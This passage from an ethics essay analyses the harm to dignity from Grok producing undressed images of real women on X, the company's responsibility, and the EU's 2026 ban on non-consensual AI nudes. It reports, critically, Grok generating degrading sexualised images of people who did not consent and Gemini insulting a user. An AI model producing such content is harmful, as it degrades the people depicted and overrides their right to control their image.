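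Not everyone who makes such pictures is angry. A man might make one of a colleague he adores and sincerely deny that he looks down on her. But he made it for his own enjoyment and gave her wishes no weight. Making it that way expresses the attitude that she is there for his use, whatever he feels about her.

In his case, harm to dignity is very close to harm to autonomy, because the disrespect consists largely of ignoring her right to decide. The two harms still differ, since the careless clerk in the quarantine example overrode the nurse's choice without treating it as unimportant.

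The pictures also affected people who weren't in them. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics had studied posts mentioning Grok and found that 81 per cent of the people shown in "minimal attire" presented as women. A woman who saw hundreds of these pictures could reasonably conclude that many users felt entitled to make them of any woman. This resembles Frydman's argument that dwarf tossing humiliated a whole community, but the argument is easier to accept here because stopping the pictures doesn't put any of the women out of work.

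### If she never finds out, or if nobody is fooled

If Ingrid never learns of the picture, it does not distress her, but she may still lose the client without knowing why, and she still has no control over her image. The picture is also still an affront to her, as the porter's mockery was to the anaesthetised patient. If the resident never shows anyone the picture, her standing among her neighbours is unaffected, but he has still used her likeness with contempt and in a way she would have refused.

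The harm is harder to identify when everyone knows the picture is false. A forged photograph of Ingrid taking a bribe would damage her because people would believe she took one, and proving the forgery would undo most of the damage. But the pictures on X were posted from a chatbot's account, so anyone who saw the originals could tell that a chatbot had made them. Copies may have fooled people elsewhere, but women objected to the originals too, so their main complaint can't have been that people believed the pictures were real.

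This is awkward for Killmister's account of social dignity. The young men who photographed Nora made her break her community's norms, but Ingrid hasn't broken any, and everyone knows it. Killmister could answer that some communities think it shameful even to appear in such a picture, or she could call making the picture an affront that does no damage.

Hampton's account fits better. The resident represents Ingrid as someone people may treat this way, and her neighbours can accept that message without believing she ever posed. They accept it when they laugh, or when they remember the picture the next time she stands up to speak. If they are disgusted with the resident instead, she may lose no standing, though he has still wronged her.

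So a label saying that a picture is AI-generated would help against the forged bribe but do little for Ingrid.

### The person who asks, the chatbot and the company

Nobody asked Gemini to insult Vidhay Reddy, so it was hard to find any contempt behind the message. With the Grok images, a person chose someone to undress. We can therefore call the images degrading without settling whether a machine can humiliate anyone. If chatbots have no attitudes, as the dominant view holds, Grok felt no contempt and was only the means of degrading someone, like the dog's dish in which the soup kitchen volunteer served a man his stew.

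Musk's warning put the responsibility on users, and they do bear a large share of it. But someone who wanted such a picture from a human artist would have had to find one willing to paint a stranger undressed from a photograph. A decent artist would have refused, and one who agreed would have shared the blame. When a chatbot does the artist's work, it can't take on his share of the blame. At least some of that share falls on the company, because it decided whether the chatbot would refuse.

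The company also did more than supply a tool. The pictures appeared on X from its own account, whereas someone who sells paintbrushes doesn't exhibit what his customers paint.

Whether the company itself showed contempt depends on what it knew and how it responded. Vergnolle reports that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This is good evidence that the company was careless, but not yet that it showed contempt.

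The company's conduct after 3 January is more damaging. Musk's warning shows that he knew by then what people might do with the tool, and the company's first restriction was to limit it on X to paying users. The British prime minister's spokesman said that this turned making unlawful images into "a premium service" and insulted victims of misogyny and sexual violence. X could reply that charging was a sensible first step because paying customers are easier to trace, but that reply is less convincing because the company left the tool free on its other app.

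Virginia goes further and alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing such pictures. No court has yet ruled on this allegation. If it is true, the company resembles Anderson and Pildes's crowd-pleasing legislators. It could have treated women's degradation as an acceptable way to attract customers without disliking women.

### What the laws call the wrong

Officials have often described the pictures as degrading, but their cases against X mostly concern risk management and harm to consumers. *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called them a violent and unacceptable form of degradation when she announced the European investigation. That investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced its risks. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood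 of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports that the two American states argue the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards. But a woman in one of the pictures may never have used X or Grok, so she need not be a consumer of either.

Since 2 December 2026, an EU-wide ban has addressed the pictures more directly. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered it through the Parliament, said that people use nudification apps "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" others.

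The ban is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a European law, say that such material endangers victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life", and may do them lasting psychological harm. They name harms to dignity, autonomy and welfare separately. Macklin could fairly answer that legislators tend to write long lists, and that two items on a list may be the same thing. The recitals also cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including Article 1, on dignity, and Article 4, which bans degrading treatment in the same terms as the article the Bouyid brothers relied on.

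The legislators appealed to dignity to justify the ban, but they defined what it covers by consent rather than by any of these harms. The rule forbids AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Using consent was sensible because, as the Canadian judges discovered, a court can establish whether someone consented much more easily than whether someone showed contempt. Because the rule concerns making the material, it applies even if the person never finds out, and it does not exempt pictures that everyone knows to be false.

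But the rule misses some degrading pictures. The recitals exclude realistic images of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. Users of X often had Grok put women in bikinis, and many of those pictures would apparently fall outside the ban, as would the swimsuit picture the resident made of Ingrid. As written, X's January restriction went further, since it covered revealing clothes in general. The regulation leaves national remedies in place, including those that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity, so Ingrid might still win in a national court.

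A separate clause bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent. Its recital mentions human dignity and the rights of the child but not autonomy, which makes sense because a very young child has hardly any autonomy to override. This wording doesn't prove that dignity explains the ban, since the recital also says that such material may normalise sexual violence against children, which endangers their welfare.

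The regulation divides responsibility between providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce the forbidden material, or if that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. This limit, similar to one the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for in April, spares a company that tries hard to prevent such pictures but sometimes fails. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material, so an accident like the one with the shop's app would not count against the person using it.

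The AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The angry resident might therefore escape the ban, even though the contempt was his, and Ingrid would then have to rely on other laws against him.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines that large give companies a strong reason to install safeguards. They help Ingrid less if, as Hampton thought, a moral injury requires a response that contradicts the false message, because a finding that a chatbot lacked adequate filters is about a product. To get a public ruling that the resident had no right to treat her that way, she would have to take him to court.
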